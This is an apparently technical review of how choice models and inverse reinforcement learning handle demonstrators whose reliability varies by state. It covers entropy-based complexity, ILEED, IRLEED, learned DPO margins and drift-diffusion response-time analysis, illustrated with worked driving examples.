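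### Complexity computed from the options

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, tried to measure the difficulty of a choice with a single computed number. In their theory, people have limited mental effort to divide among their choices. Without effort, the options look alike and people choose at random. More effort makes the differences clearer, and complexity makes them harder to see. People put more effort into a choice when choosing correctly benefits them more, so they think less about a cola than about a main course.

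This theory makes the exclusion condition harder to meet, because effort links the coefficient to the stakes. Swait and Adamowicz could not observe effort, so they left it out of the model they fitted and kept complexity. They measured complexity by entropy:

H = −Σ q_j ln q_j, with q_j = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k).

V_j is the value of option j, a weighted sum of attributes such as price, and q_j is the probability of choosing it if β were 1. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to win and highest when all are equally good. For two options, a gap of 3 gives an entropy of 0.19 and a tie gives 0.69. The coefficient is then

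β = exp(aH + bH²),

where a and b are numbers to estimate. The squared term allows for people who concentrate harder as a choice gets more complex, up to the point where they resort to shortcuts.

They fitted the model to four sets of real choices, listed first in the table, and six sets of hypothetical choices from surveys. The improvement in fit is a chi-squared statistic, which must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level.

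| Data set | Options | Choices | Improvement in fit | Noise as entropy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 3 | 1,641 | 136.6 | falls |
| Canoeing sites | 5 | 1,723 | 4.2 | no clear effect |
| Commuting in São Paulo | 7 | 2,826 | 34.7 | rises, then falls |
| Courier services | 9 | 1,670 | 82.6 | rises, then falls |
| Apartments | 3 | 567 | 14.5 | rises, then falls |
| Moose-hunting sites | 3 | 832 | 18.8 | falls |
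| Orange juice | 4 | 1,120 | 88.8 | rises, then falls |
| Orange juice bundles | 4 | 2,909 | 0.5 | no clear effect |
| Camp sites, Atlantic | 6 | 8,463 | 24.2 | falls |
| Camp sites, West | 6 | 13,955 | 10.3 | falls |

A constant coefficient fitted significantly worse in eight of the ten. The effect was large in the orange juice survey, where the estimates imply that β was more than four times as high at an entropy of 1.25 as at 0.54. In the western camp-site survey it was tiny, but still statistically significant with almost 14,000 choices. Swait and Adamowicz suspect that the canoeing data covered too narrow a range of entropies to show an effect, but that explanation does not work for the juice bundles.

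In four data sets, people became steadily more consistent as the options got closer, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty lowered the coefficient. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people tried harder, or that the noise shrank because the options were almost equally good. Lapses could produce the same pattern, since they reduce the effective coefficient most where the gap between options is large and entropy is low.

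Swait and Adamowicz warn that ignoring complexity biases the estimated preferences. The argument holds for any model of this type, as it does in Allison's example of the biochemists. But they do not print the preference weights with and without the correction side by side, so their results don't show how large the bias is. They also acknowledge that differences in taste between people could account for part of what they attribute to complexity.

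Entropy can be computed from the values being inferred without circularity, because each candidate set of preference weights implies an entropy, a coefficient and a probability for each choice, and the fit compares candidates by those probabilities. But entropy fails the exclusion condition. With two options it depends only on the gap, so β · Δ is a function of Δ alone, and two states with equal gaps get equal coefficients even if the demonstrator is rushed in one of them. If this function is increasing, as it is with the orange juice estimates, the state with the higher log-odds must have the larger gap. The entropy model therefore cannot infer that the roundabout matters more than the car park from accuracies of 82% and 95%.

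Having more options helps a little in estimating a and b, because entropy then also depends on how many options there are and how good the others are. But Swait and Adamowicz can estimate a and b mainly because they assume that value is a weighted sum of attributes. If the tenth dollar matters less than the first, the entropy term may absorb that curvature, which would then be mistaken for an effect of complexity. The lottery-complexity index avoided this problem because its measure of difficulty came from a task with known answers.

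### Where the coefficient enters a sequence of decisions

Lerner applies a learned coefficient to whole trajectories, the sequences of states that a person passes through. In his model,

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(−Σ β(s) c(s)),

where the sum runs over the states visited and c(s) is the cost of a state, or minus its reward. Both β(s) and c(s) are weighted sums of the same features.

β(s) and c(s) are weighted sums of the same features, so swapping their weights leaves every product β(s)c(s), and hence every probability, unchanged. One person's data therefore cannot separate reward from reliability in his model. He addresses this by observing several people who share a reward. A weighted sum can also make β negative, which the exponential rule cannot.

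The only result is a small test in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. Lerner generated trajectories using cost weights of 0 and 1 and reliability weights of 1 and 100. He reports that Bayesian inference over a discrete set of candidates recovered the weights accurately, but says he had not compiled rigorous results. If the candidates had included the swapped weights with equal prior probability, the trajectories could not have ruled them out.

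Lerner also planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. He wanted to check whether optimising the learned reward would score well in the game, and whether the model predicted people's next actions better than a model with a constant β. In another test, he planned to guess people's goals from the first part of their path through a gridworld. He did not get results from any of these experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the model describes people.

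The formula has another problem, which more data would not solve. If we define a new cost as β(s) · c(s), the model becomes an ordinary trajectory model with β = 1. A low coefficient in a state therefore reduces that state's weight when the demonstrator plans a route, but does not make the demonstrator's choices there less reliable.

Suppose a driver at a fork can take a back street that costs 2 or a roundabout that costs 3. Both lead to the same two exits, one of which costs 2 more than the other. The coefficient is 0.5 at the roundabout and 1 everywhere else. In Lerner's model, the roundabout's weighted cost is 1.5, so it appears to cost less than the back street, whose weighted cost is 2.

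| Choice | β(s) multiplies the state's cost | β(s) multiplies the value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Back street over roundabout, at the fork | 38% | 73% |
| Better exit, at the roundabout | 88% | 73% |

When β(s) multiplies the cost, the driver usually takes the worse route at the fork, where the choice is easy, and chooses exits at the roundabout as well as anywhere else. When β(s) multiplies the value gap, the driver chooses well at the fork and errs more at the roundabout, as someone struggling with traffic would. (If states carried rewards instead of costs, a low β(s) in Lerner's model would put the driver off hard states instead of attracting them.)

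Transport researchers already have a model that puts the coefficient on the choice itself. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (2023) sets out this "nested recursive logit" for a traveller moving through a network. The value of a junction k is

V(k) = μ(k) · ln Σ exp([v(a|k) + V(a)] / μ(k)),

where v(a|k) is the immediate value of going from k to a, the sum runs over the possible next places, and μ(k) is the spread of the noise, or 1/β(k). The probability of choosing a is exp([v(a|k) + V(a) − V(k)] / μ(k)), so a larger spread at one junction brings the choice there closer to chance.

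Mai and colleagues introduced the model in 2015. According to *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), they let the spread depend on the number of outgoing links, which might plausibly affect reliability without affecting the value gap. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) reports that varying the spread often improves the fit to observed routes. But the better fit is weak evidence about reliability, because Mai and colleagues introduced the varying spread to handle overlapping routes, which are not necessarily hard to choose between. Varying the spread also takes more computing, because solving a single system of linear equations no longer gives the values.

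### Demonstrators who foresee their own errors

The formula for V(k) also assumes that travellers expect their later choices to be imperfect. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) uses a simpler convention, in which a demonstrator errs now but plans as if every later choice will be perfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard baseline that uses "soft" values like those of the nested recursive logit, with one coefficient per demonstrator.

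Soft values include later randomness as a benefit. This makes sense if the noise represents real advantages that the traveller notices and the analyst does not, such as a pleasant view. Someone who expects to make mistakes would instead subtract the loss expected from those mistakes.

Suppose a driver on an easy approach road, where β is 3, can enter the roundabout or take a detour that reduces reward by 0.3. At the roundabout, the gap is 3 and β is 0.5, so the driver errs 18% of the time. The roundabout reduces reward only through these errors.

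| What the driver expects | Value of entering the roundabout | Share of times the driver enters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices later | 0 | 71% |
| Later errors, counted as losses | −0.55 | 32% |
| Later noise, counted as a benefit | +0.40 | 89% |

The driver who counts errors as losses mostly takes the detour. This is sensible for this driver but worse for anyone who would drive perfectly afterwards. A learner that assumed the driver expected perfect choices would infer that the roundabout itself carried a penalty of 0.55. An automated car with that reward would give up 0.3 in reward to avoid a roundabout it could have driven through without loss.

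An observer who knew that the driver foresees errors could infer from the detours an expected loss of 0.55 at the roundabout. Dividing that loss by the 18% error rate gives the gap of 3 without any estimate of β at the roundabout. This works only if the driver has no other reason to avoid the roundabout and the observer knows the coefficient on the approach road and how much reward the driver loses by taking the detour.

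### Learned coefficients in language-model training

Recent work on state-dependent noise deals mainly with single choices between language-model answers, with the prompt treated as the state. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt its own spread q, the reciprocal of β. As with any state-specific coefficient, choices alone determine only the gap divided by q.

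They bring in annotators' grades of how strongly they prefer one answer, and convert each grade into a fixed margin in units of reward. The model scores a comparison as (gap − margin) / q. Suppose that for one prompt the margin is 1 for answer A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Adding the scores for A over B and B over C and subtracting the score for A over C therefore removes all the gaps and leaves

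(−1 − 1 + 3) / q = 1/q.

If the margin for A over C had been 2, the result would have been zero for any value of q. Khorasani and colleagues prove more generally that the scores determine q unless each answer can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between two answers' numbers.

The theorem assumes the scores are known, but most prompts in the training data have only one pair of answers. In practice, a network predicts q from features of the prompt and keeps it between ½ and 2. On 800 test prompts, with another model as judge, a language model trained with the learned q and an adjustment for answer length won 57.7% of comparisons against one trained with q fixed at 1.

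This supports using the learned q as a training aid, but it doesn't establish that q measures human reliability. Khorasani and colleagues say q may reflect other errors in their procedure. They construct a case in which prompts with more variable answer lengths receive a larger q even though the preferences are equally clear, so they adjust for length.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer its own spread instead of giving one to the prompt. They add two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the noise follows a bell curve. If an answer passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its average reward is 1 and its spread is 1. If it passes the low threshold only 69% of the time and the high-threshold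 rate is unchanged, its average stays at 1 but its spread is 2.

Like a pair of outcomes that two states share, the thresholds provide a distance in reward that is the same in every state. But Fang and colleagues generated the labels with existing reward models and language-model judges, so the scale they recover depends on how those models grade.

Researchers who study sequential demonstrations have been slower to adopt such methods. Mai and colleagues let the spread vary from junction to junction in 2015, but in 2026 *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still described a single coefficient chosen by the designer as the norm among Bayesian methods.

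## Combining demonstrators with different strengths

Lerner hoped to remove the ambiguity in one person's data by observing several people who share a reward. People differ in what they find hard. If a taxi driver rarely errs at a roundabout where a novice often does, both face the same value gap, so the difference must come from their coefficients. Write β_i(s) for the coefficient of demonstrator i in state s. For two demonstrators i and j in the same state,

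log-odds of i / log-odds of j = β_i(s) / β_j(s),

because Δ(s) cancels. Several demonstrators therefore reveal who is more reliable in each state, and by what factor. To compare the gaps in two states, an observer also needs to know how one person's reliability changes between them.

### Estimating who is good at what

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called ILEED for data from people of unknown and uneven skill. Imitation learning copies behaviour without inferring a reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits one policy to everybody's choices and so averages good choices with bad ones. ILEED instead estimates the best policy together with each person's expertise in each state:

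1. A neural network turns each state s into a short list of numbers f(s), the state embedding. Each number stands for how much some skill matters in that state. Nobody names the skills in advance.
2. Each demonstrator i gets a list ω_i of the same length, the demonstrator embedding, which stands for how good that person is at each skill.
3. The method multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This gives an expertise ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i) between 0 and 1.
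4. The person's choices are a mixture of the best policy π* and random choice among the k actions: P_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / k.
5. The fit adjusts the network, the demonstrator embeddings and π* together until the observed choices are as probable as possible.

So 1 − ρ_i(s) is a lapse rate that depends on the person and the state. (For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, low expertise widens the spread around the best movement instead.)

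In a small example from the paper, three actions are available in one state, and the best policy takes one of them 80% of the time. One demonstrator is fully expert in that state. The other lacks the relevant skill and has an expertise of 0.14, so it takes the action 0.14 × 80% + 0.86 / 3 = 40% of the time. Behavioural cloning learns to take it 60% of the time, while ILEED can recover the 80%.

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7% in the final reward. The 21 appear to include ties, since their gridworld and robot results cover 23 settings, and ILEED scored higher than every listed rival in 13 of them, tied with the best rival in 8 and scored lower in 2. Some differences were large. In a gridworld with moving obstacles, where only one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent, ILEED earned 0.91 out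 of 1 and behavioural cloning earned 0.18. With human demonstrations of a robot arm placing a nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest rival.

The chess test used endings with only kings and pawns, from a database of about 10 million online games. Beliaev and colleagues divided the players into five groups by rating, and ILEED estimated each group's expertise without using the ratings. The estimates rose from 0.9207 for the lowest-rated group to 0.9329 for the highest, although those for the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

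In all of these tests, each demonstrator had a single expertise value across all states, because letting it vary by state had not improved performance. The chess estimates therefore show which players are stronger overall, but not how their strength varies by position. They could not have detected the endings in which Anderson and colleagues found that stronger players erred more often.

Only one experiment used state-dependent expertise. An agent had to unlock a door, cross a strip of lava and reach a target, and each of three simulated demonstrators was skilled in a different one of these tasks. When the demonstrators acted almost entirely at random in the other two tasks, ILEED earned 0.70 and the best demonstrator earned 0.44. ILEED earned only 0.19 when it used a single expertise value per demonstrator, and 0.10 when it had no information about who had made which choice. This is good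 evidence that the method can combine strengths, but the experiment was designed so that every task had one demonstrator who always followed a policy trained for it, while the other two erred at random.

ILEED may work less well when mistakes are not random. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated robots whose bad demonstrations came from a partly trained controller. ILEED scored higher than behavioural cloning in only five of eight tests. They were promoting a rival method, and attribute ILEED's low scores partly to its sensitivity to the quality of the state embeddings and to sparse data. The kind of mistake may also matter, because a partly trained controller is likely to repeat the same mistakes, while ILEED models mistakes as random.

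### When expertise cannot excuse a wrong policy

Suppose the best policy takes the better of two actions 90% of the time. Demonstrators A and B have expertise 50% and 73%, so they choose the better action 70% and 79% of the time. The same choices also fit a best policy that takes the better action only 83% of the time, if both demonstrators' expertise is a fifth higher, at 60% and 88%. The learner therefore can't distinguish a less decisive best policy from less expert demonstrators, which is close to the confusion between a small gap and a hard state.

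Beliaev and colleagues prove a lemma about when the learner can rule out such alternatives. They assume that the state embeddings are known and that each state's embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings of other states. A person's expertise in some states then determines their expertise in others, so the learner can't freely adjust expertise in each state to make a wrong policy fit the demonstrations.

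For example, suppose a single skill matters twice as much in a second state as in the first. Every demonstrator's log-odds of expertise, ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)], then double. A's true expertise stays at 50% and B's rises from 73% to 88%. If the learner instead estimates 60% for A and 88% for B in the first state, doubling the log-odds gives 69% and 98% in the second. Relative to the true values in the second state, these estimates are 38% too high for A and 11% too high for B. A less decisive best policy could compensate only if both were too high by the same factor, so the learner's estimates don't fit the second state.

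With only one demonstrator, the learner could have found a policy for the second state that compensated exactly. Two demonstrators are enough to prevent this in the example. The lemma requires that no policy compensates exactly for all demonstrators at once, and such a coincidence becomes less likely as their number grows. However, if the embeddings of different states are unrelated, extra demonstrators don't help, because the learner can still raise every demonstrator's expertise in one state without affecting the others.

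The lemma relies heavily on the embedding being known, since this fixes in advance how the demands of one state relate to those of another. In practice ILEED learns the embedding from the same choices, a case the lemma does not cover. Beliaev and colleagues say that learning a good embedding can be difficult when demonstrators leave parts of the environment unexplored, and they had not yet compared estimated expertise with true expertise in settings where expertise varies by state.

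Even when the lemma applies, it identifies only a policy, not the sizes of rewards. Suppose the recovered policy chooses the better action 95% of the time in the car park and 82% at the roundabout. Under ILEED, a driver who does exactly this would count as fully expert in both places. An observer would still need that driver's coefficient in each state to convert the percentages into value gaps. If the recovered policy always takes the best action, it contains no information about reward sizes.

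### A coefficient and a reward bias for each person

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the approach to infer a reward. In their method, IRLEED, person i acts on a personal reward

r_i = r + ε_i,

where r is the true reward that the method seeks and ε_i is that person's bias. The person then follows the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β_i, applied to the soft values described earlier. A driver who overestimates the cost of a lost minute has a bias, and one who chooses erratically has a low β_i. A large enough bias would make someone favour the worse action, which the assumption used throughout this analysis excludes.

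The fit compares the totals from each person's behaviour, such as minutes lost and near misses, with the current model's predictions. It adjusts r to reduce these differences across everyone, giving more weight to people with a high β_i, and adjusts each ε_i to reduce them for that person alone. It raises β_i when the person earns more of their personal reward than the model predicted, and lowers it when they earn less.

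The choices of person i determine at most the product β_i · (r + ε_i). Suppose both coefficients are 1, and one driver's personal reward gives a minute a weight of 1 and a near miss 3, while another's gives both a weight of 1. The true reward r could be the first driver's, with the second driver biased, or the reverse. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the fit could even set this shared reward to zero and attribute everything to personal biases. Their neural-network versions penalise large biases, so the choice among these explanations depends on the penalty as well as the data.

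In grid simulations with five demonstrators and 121 combinations of bias and precision, policies trained on IRLEED's reward did 30.3% better on average than those from a standard method that treats all demonstrators as one. The advantage grew with the biases, especially when demonstrators chose precisely, which suggests that modelling bias contributed more than modelling precision. In the game Lunar Lander, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score, compared with 0.84 for ILEED. On two Atari games, with data that mixed human and simulated play, IRLEED did 17% better than the method it was built on.

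These scores measure how well the resulting policy performs. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only on the grid. Demonstrators there visited one corner too often, and the standard method overvalued that corner, while IRLEED largely avoided this mistake. They give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the standard method.

More importantly for comparisons across states, β_i is the same in every state. Suppose the true gaps are still 1 in the car park and 3 at the roundabout. The original driver has coefficients of 3 and 0.5, so the log-odds are 3 and 1.5. A second driver, who is used to roundabouts, has a coefficient of 1 in both places, so the log-odds are 1 and 3.

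| | Gap, car park | Gap, roundabout | Roundabout ÷ car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| First driver's apparent gaps, β = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second driver's apparent gaps, β = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared gaps with the smallest squared biases | 2 | 2.25 | 1.1 |

With both coefficients set to 1, the model can explain the disagreement only by assigning the drivers different biases. It then wrongly treats the first driver's trouble with roundabouts as a lack of concern about them, and part of the error ends up in the shared reward.

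### Difficulty that everyone shares

A model could drop the biases and use a separate coefficient for each person in each state. It would correctly attribute the two drivers' disagreement to a difference in skill, but it would still not identify the ratio of the gaps.

Choose any positive number c(s) for each state. Multiply every demonstrator's coefficient β_i(s) by c(s) and divide the gap Δ(s) by c(s). Each person's log-odds become

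[β_i(s) · c(s)] × [Δ(s) / c(s)] = β_i(s) · Δ(s),

which is what they were before. With the optimal values V held fixed, the formula from the non-identification proof turns the new gaps into a reward that all the demonstrators share.

Suppose an expert has log-odds of 4 in state A and 2 in state B, and a novice has log-odds of 2 and 1. The expert chooses correctly 98% and 88% of the time, and the novice 88% and 73%. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

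| Explanation | Gap, A | Gap, B | Expert's β in A and B | Novice's β in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B matters half as much | 4 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| B matters equally but is harder | 4 | 4 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| B matters ten times as much and is much harder | 4 | 40 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.025 |

The expert is twice as reliable as the novice in every row, and we can learn nothing more by comparing them. IRLEED can reproduce the data with the first row and no biases, so a perfect fit would not rule out that B is hard for both. Adding a thousand demonstrators would not help either, because each would add one log-odds and one unknown coefficient per state. If one of them found B easier than the expert does, we would learn only that their skills differ.

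With three or more actions, several demonstrators provide a useful check. The ratio of two gaps within a state should be the same for everyone, because each person's coefficient cancels. At the junction described earlier, where one driver's log-odds were 0.69 and 2.77, a driver half as reliable should have log-odds of 0.35 and 1.39, again a ratio of 4. A clearly different ratio would mean that the drivers disagree about the rewards, that they lapse, or that some comparisons are harder for one driver than for the other. But passing the check gives no information about c(s), because c(s) also cancels.

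Models of crowd work have the same limit. For example, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert one coefficient, which multiplies a reward difference common to all experts and is negative for those who systematically reverse their answers.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also learns rewards together with each worker's competence. If every worker finds a comparison hard, a model with one coefficient per worker will assign the two items almost equal rewards. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) estimates each item's difficulty, and reports gains only when enough people label each item. But its labels are right or wrong, so there is no difference in value between two items that could be confused with difficulty.

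Demonstrators who plan differently are a partial exception. Someone who cares less about the future has different value gaps under the same reward, so if everyone's gaps are rescaled by one c(s), usually no shared reward fits them all. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which demonstrations from two such people, like those from one person in two environments, identify the reward up to a constant when the coefficients are known. If the two people's coefficients are unknown and unrelated, the earlier count of equations has 4n unknowns instead of 3n, so identifying the reward takes about four actions per state instead of three.

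### Assuming that someone is at home in every state

An observer could compare reward gaps across states by assuming that each state has at least one demonstrator who is fully competent in it, and that all such demonstrators are equally reliable in their own states. The highest coefficient is then the same in every state, so the reward gaps are proportional to the highest log-odds.

If the expert and the novice are the only demonstrators, the expert has the highest log-odds in both states, and the assumption selects the first row of the table. Adding a specialist with log-odds of 1 in A and 4 in B makes the highest log-odds 4 in both states, so the gaps are equal and the second row is correct. The expert's log-odds were lower in B because B was harder for the expert, which the observer could not have known from the expert and the novice alone.

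The assumption fails when a state is hard for everybody. Fog slows even the best driver's judgement, and no chess player has time to think with two seconds left. If the specialist's coefficient in B were 0.5 instead of 1, the highest log-odds there would be 2, and the observer would infer that B matters half as much as A, even though they matter equally. The assumption also fails if the right specialist is missing from the data, and the observer can't tell from the choices that this has happened.

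Estimating the highest log-odds is also difficult. Someone with log-odds of 4 errs about once in 56 choices. If twenty such people each make 200 choices, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of them makes no mistakes. In that case, the highest observed log-odds are infinite. States with more demonstrators will tend to look more important for this reason alone. A lapse rate that differs between states would also distort the comparison, because it caps even a specialist's log-odds.

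Pan and colleagues make a related assumption in their method. They give each demonstrator one overall expertise level and train a classifier to guess who made each choice, since choices typical of stronger demonstrators are more likely to be good. To make the expertise levels identifiable, they assume that the data contain some choices that almost certainly came from the best policy and some that almost certainly did not. The method can still swap good and bad, so an expert has to check a few choices, though one check worked about as well as five. The resulting score is the probability that a choice came from the best policy. An easy, trivial choice can score as high as a vital one, so the score does not measure how much better one choice is than another.

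Another approach assumes limits on how much each demonstrator loses instead of making assumptions about coefficients. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that adding imperfect experts with known shortfalls to an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires no optimal expert and keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's loss stays within a declared bound. Such a bound can limit a gap. If a driver errs 18% of the time at the roundabout and loses at most 0.6 per visit through these errors, the gap there is at most 3.3, whatever the coefficient.

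The paper tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that assumed a coefficient of 1 for everyone, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The test shows that partial experts can together reveal the best policy, but it did not check the relative sizes of the gaps. The bounds must also come from outside the data, in the same units as the reward, and a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

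A designer can also try to make demonstrators reliable where it matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on particular features of the reward. The learner assigns a high coefficient to those features and a low one to the rest, and assumes that the underlying reward has not changed. This gives the learner information about reliability that the original choices lacked, provided that people can follow the request. Asking a driver to watch for cyclists may work in light traffic but fail at a crowded roundabout, where inattention is not the only source of error.

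## Using response times and the demonstrator's experience

Most recordings of demonstrations show both what the demonstrator chose and how long each choice took. A driver who takes half a second to decide to wait and one who takes five seconds count equally in the log-odds, although the slower one probably found the decision harder. An observer who uses the times can correct for haste, but not for every kind of difficulty.

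### Evidence that drifts to a threshold

The usual account of response times in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978. A person who compares two actions gathers evidence, starting from zero. The evidence moves towards the better action at an average rate v, called the drift, and fluctuates at random along the way. After time τ it stands at

E(τ) = vτ + B(τ),

where B(τ) is a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person takes the better action if the evidence reaches a threshold a first, and the worse action if it reaches −a first.

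Let p be the probability of taking the better action. The average of exp(−2vE) stays at its starting value of 1 throughout, so at the moment of decision

p · exp(−2av) + (1 − p) · exp(2av) = 1.

Solving for p gives odds of exp(2av), so the log-odds are 2av. The evidence also grows by v per unit of time on average, so its average at the decision is v times the mean decision time. That average must equal a · p − a · (1 − p), which is a · tanh(av), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. Therefore

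mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av).

The log-odds formula is the Boltzmann rule again. If the drift equals the value gap, β is 2a, twice the amount of evidence the person requires before acting. Someone in a hurry requires less evidence, so they decide faster and make more errors.

The observer now has two measurements and two unknowns. Half the log-odds is av. The share of better choices minus the share of worse ones, divided by the mean decision time, is v/a. Multiplying the two gives v², so

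v = √[(log-odds / 2) × (2p − 1) / mean decision time].

Take one state in which the demonstrator has plenty of time and another in which the demonstrator is in a hurry:

| State | Threshold a | Drift v | Better choices | Log-odds | Mean decision time | v/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 2 | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.23 | 2 |

A learner that sees only the choices and assumes a single β would infer that the value gap is twice as large in the unhurried decision as in the hurried one. The formula recovers a drift of 1 for the hurried decision and 0.5 for the unhurried one, so if drift measures the value gap, the hurried decision has the larger gap, by a factor of two.

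The calculation needs the decision time, but the measured response time also includes the time to see the options and move a hand. If that takes 0.3 seconds in both states and the observer doesn't subtract it, the hurried drift appears to be 1.4 times the unhurried drift instead of twice. The error is larger when the extra time differs between states, for example because one question has more text to read. The formulas also assume that the threshold stays constant during a decision. Under a deadline, people may accept less evidence as time runs out, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that no simple formula exists for thresholds that shrink.

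### Haste and hard evidence

Nothing so far guarantees that drift equals the value gap. Write

v = k(s) · Δ(s),

where k(s) measures how readable the evidence is in state s. Fog lowers k(s), because the same difference between waiting and pulling out gives a weaker signal per second. More random fluctuation has the same effect, since the model can always be rescaled to a fluctuation of 1 by shrinking the drift and the threshold.

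Both the log-odds and the decision time depend on k(s) and Δ(s) only through their product. The unhurried drift of 0.5 could come from a gap of 0.5 with clear evidence (k = 1) or a gap of 5 with weak evidence (k = 0.1), and both predict the same choices and response times. In terms of the rationality coefficient, β(s) = 2 · a(s) · k(s). Response times identify a(s) but not k(s). If k is the same in every state, the observer can compare gaps across states. Otherwise the ratios of the k(s) remain unknown, just as the ratios of the β(s) did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed rule for turning value gaps into drifts, except that the two must have the same sign.

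Times do at least show which kind of unreliability is at work. Starting from the unhurried state, halving the threshold and halving the drift both reduce accuracy to 73%:

| Change | a | v | Better choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Less evidence demanded | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weaker evidence | 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |

In the amateur chess games described earlier, players blundered more often on moves that took them longer, which fits weaker evidence rather than haste. With fixed thresholds, right and wrong choices in the same position should take equally long on average, so the link would have to come from some positions having lower drift than others. (If thresholds shrink during a decision, slow choices are less accurate even within one position, which may explain part of the link.) The stakes in those positions differed by at most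 a factor of two, so a wide spread in drift would mostly reflect k(s). A learner that treated slow, inaccurate play as a sign of small gaps would infer that players hardly cared about the positions they struggled with most.

### What times can show without the drift-diffusion model

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove three theorems under a weaker assumption than the drift-diffusion model. Each time a person compares two options, they form a momentary impression of the difference in value. These impressions vary between occasions, and their average is the true difference. The person picks the option that the impression favours, and decides faster the larger the impression is. A single decreasing function r, whose exact form may be unknown, converts the size of an impression into a response time.

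Their first theorem makes no assumption about the noise in the impressions. It shows that x is at least as good as y if, for every time t, the person chooses x within t at least as often as y. In the earlier example, the impression favoured x by 1 on 60% of occasions and y by 2 on the other 40%, so y was better on average. If r is 1 divided by the size of the impression, choices of y take half a second and choices of x take a full second. Within 0.7 seconds, the person has chosen y on 40% of occasions and x on none. The condition therefore fails, and the observer does not wrongly conclude that x is better because it is chosen more often.

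This theorem concerns the order of two options within one choice problem, so it still applies when problems differ in difficulty. An observer can use it to check the standing assumption that demonstrators favour the better action. The check still works with random delays in the cases that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analyse, where the noise in the impressions is symmetric and the delays are unrelated to it. But it can't detect the mistake of a driver who firmly believes that lorries give way, because that driver's impressions are wrong on average.

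Comparing value gaps across choice problems requires the second theorem, which assumes that the noise is symmetric around the true gap. The spread of the noise may differ between problems, so β(s) may vary. By symmetry, impressions larger than twice the gap are as common as impressions that favour the worse option, which an observer can count because they lead to errors. Impressions larger than twice the gap also produce the fastest correct choices. If the person is right 80% of the time, 20% of impressions exceed twice the gap, and these account for the fastest quarter of the correct choices. The slowest time in that quarter equals r(2Δ), and a shorter time means a larger gap.

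In the running example, the gaps are 1 in the car park and 3 at the roundabout, and the driver is right 95% and 82% of the time. The relevant response times are the 5th percentile for correct choices in the car park and the 22nd percentile for those at the roundabout. If r is again 1 divided by the size of the impression, these times are 0.50 and 0.17 seconds, and the observer correctly concludes that the roundabout matters more. The observer learns only the order of the gaps, because finding their ratio would require knowing r. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the result to rank two options a person has compared with a common third option but never with each other, but their proof covers the order of the gaps in any two choice problems.

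The coefficient can differ between states, but the comparison requires r to be the same in all states. If the driver is in a hurry in the car park and responds four times as fast to any given impression, the time there falls to 0.125 seconds and the car park wrongly appears to matter more. The same error occurs if heavy traffic makes every response at the roundabout four times as slow, which raises the time there to 0.67 seconds. The chess evidence suggests that this second failure is common, since hard positions led to slower and worse moves.

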